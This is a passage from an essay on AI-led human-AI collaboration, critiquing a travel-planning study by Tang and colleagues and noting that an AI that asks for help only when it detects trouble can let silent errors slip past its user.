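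The design avoids some of the problems of passive monitoring. The user doesn't have to watch the AI, and when it prompts her, she has a real decision to make. The design also relies less on her judgment of her own ability, because she no longer decides for each step whether she or the machine should do it. Someone with a strong human superiority bias might resent this, and some participants did say they felt "carried along".

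The experiment doesn't show that putting the AI in charge caused the improvement. The new system also asked people about their preferences and guided them step by step, and an assistant could do both while leaving the person in charge. Tang and colleagues didn't test the AI alone either, so we can't tell how much the people contributed to, for example, keeping a travel plan within budget.

A more serious problem with using such a system where errors are dangerous is that the AI asks for help only when it detects a need for it. If it makes a mistake without any sign of trouble, it won't ask for help, and the user has no general duty to check. Bainbridge's operators were at least responsible for noticing such mistakes. To test whether people can still catch them, researchers could have the AI make a serious error early in a plan, ask for no help with it, and then present the finished plan for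 approval.
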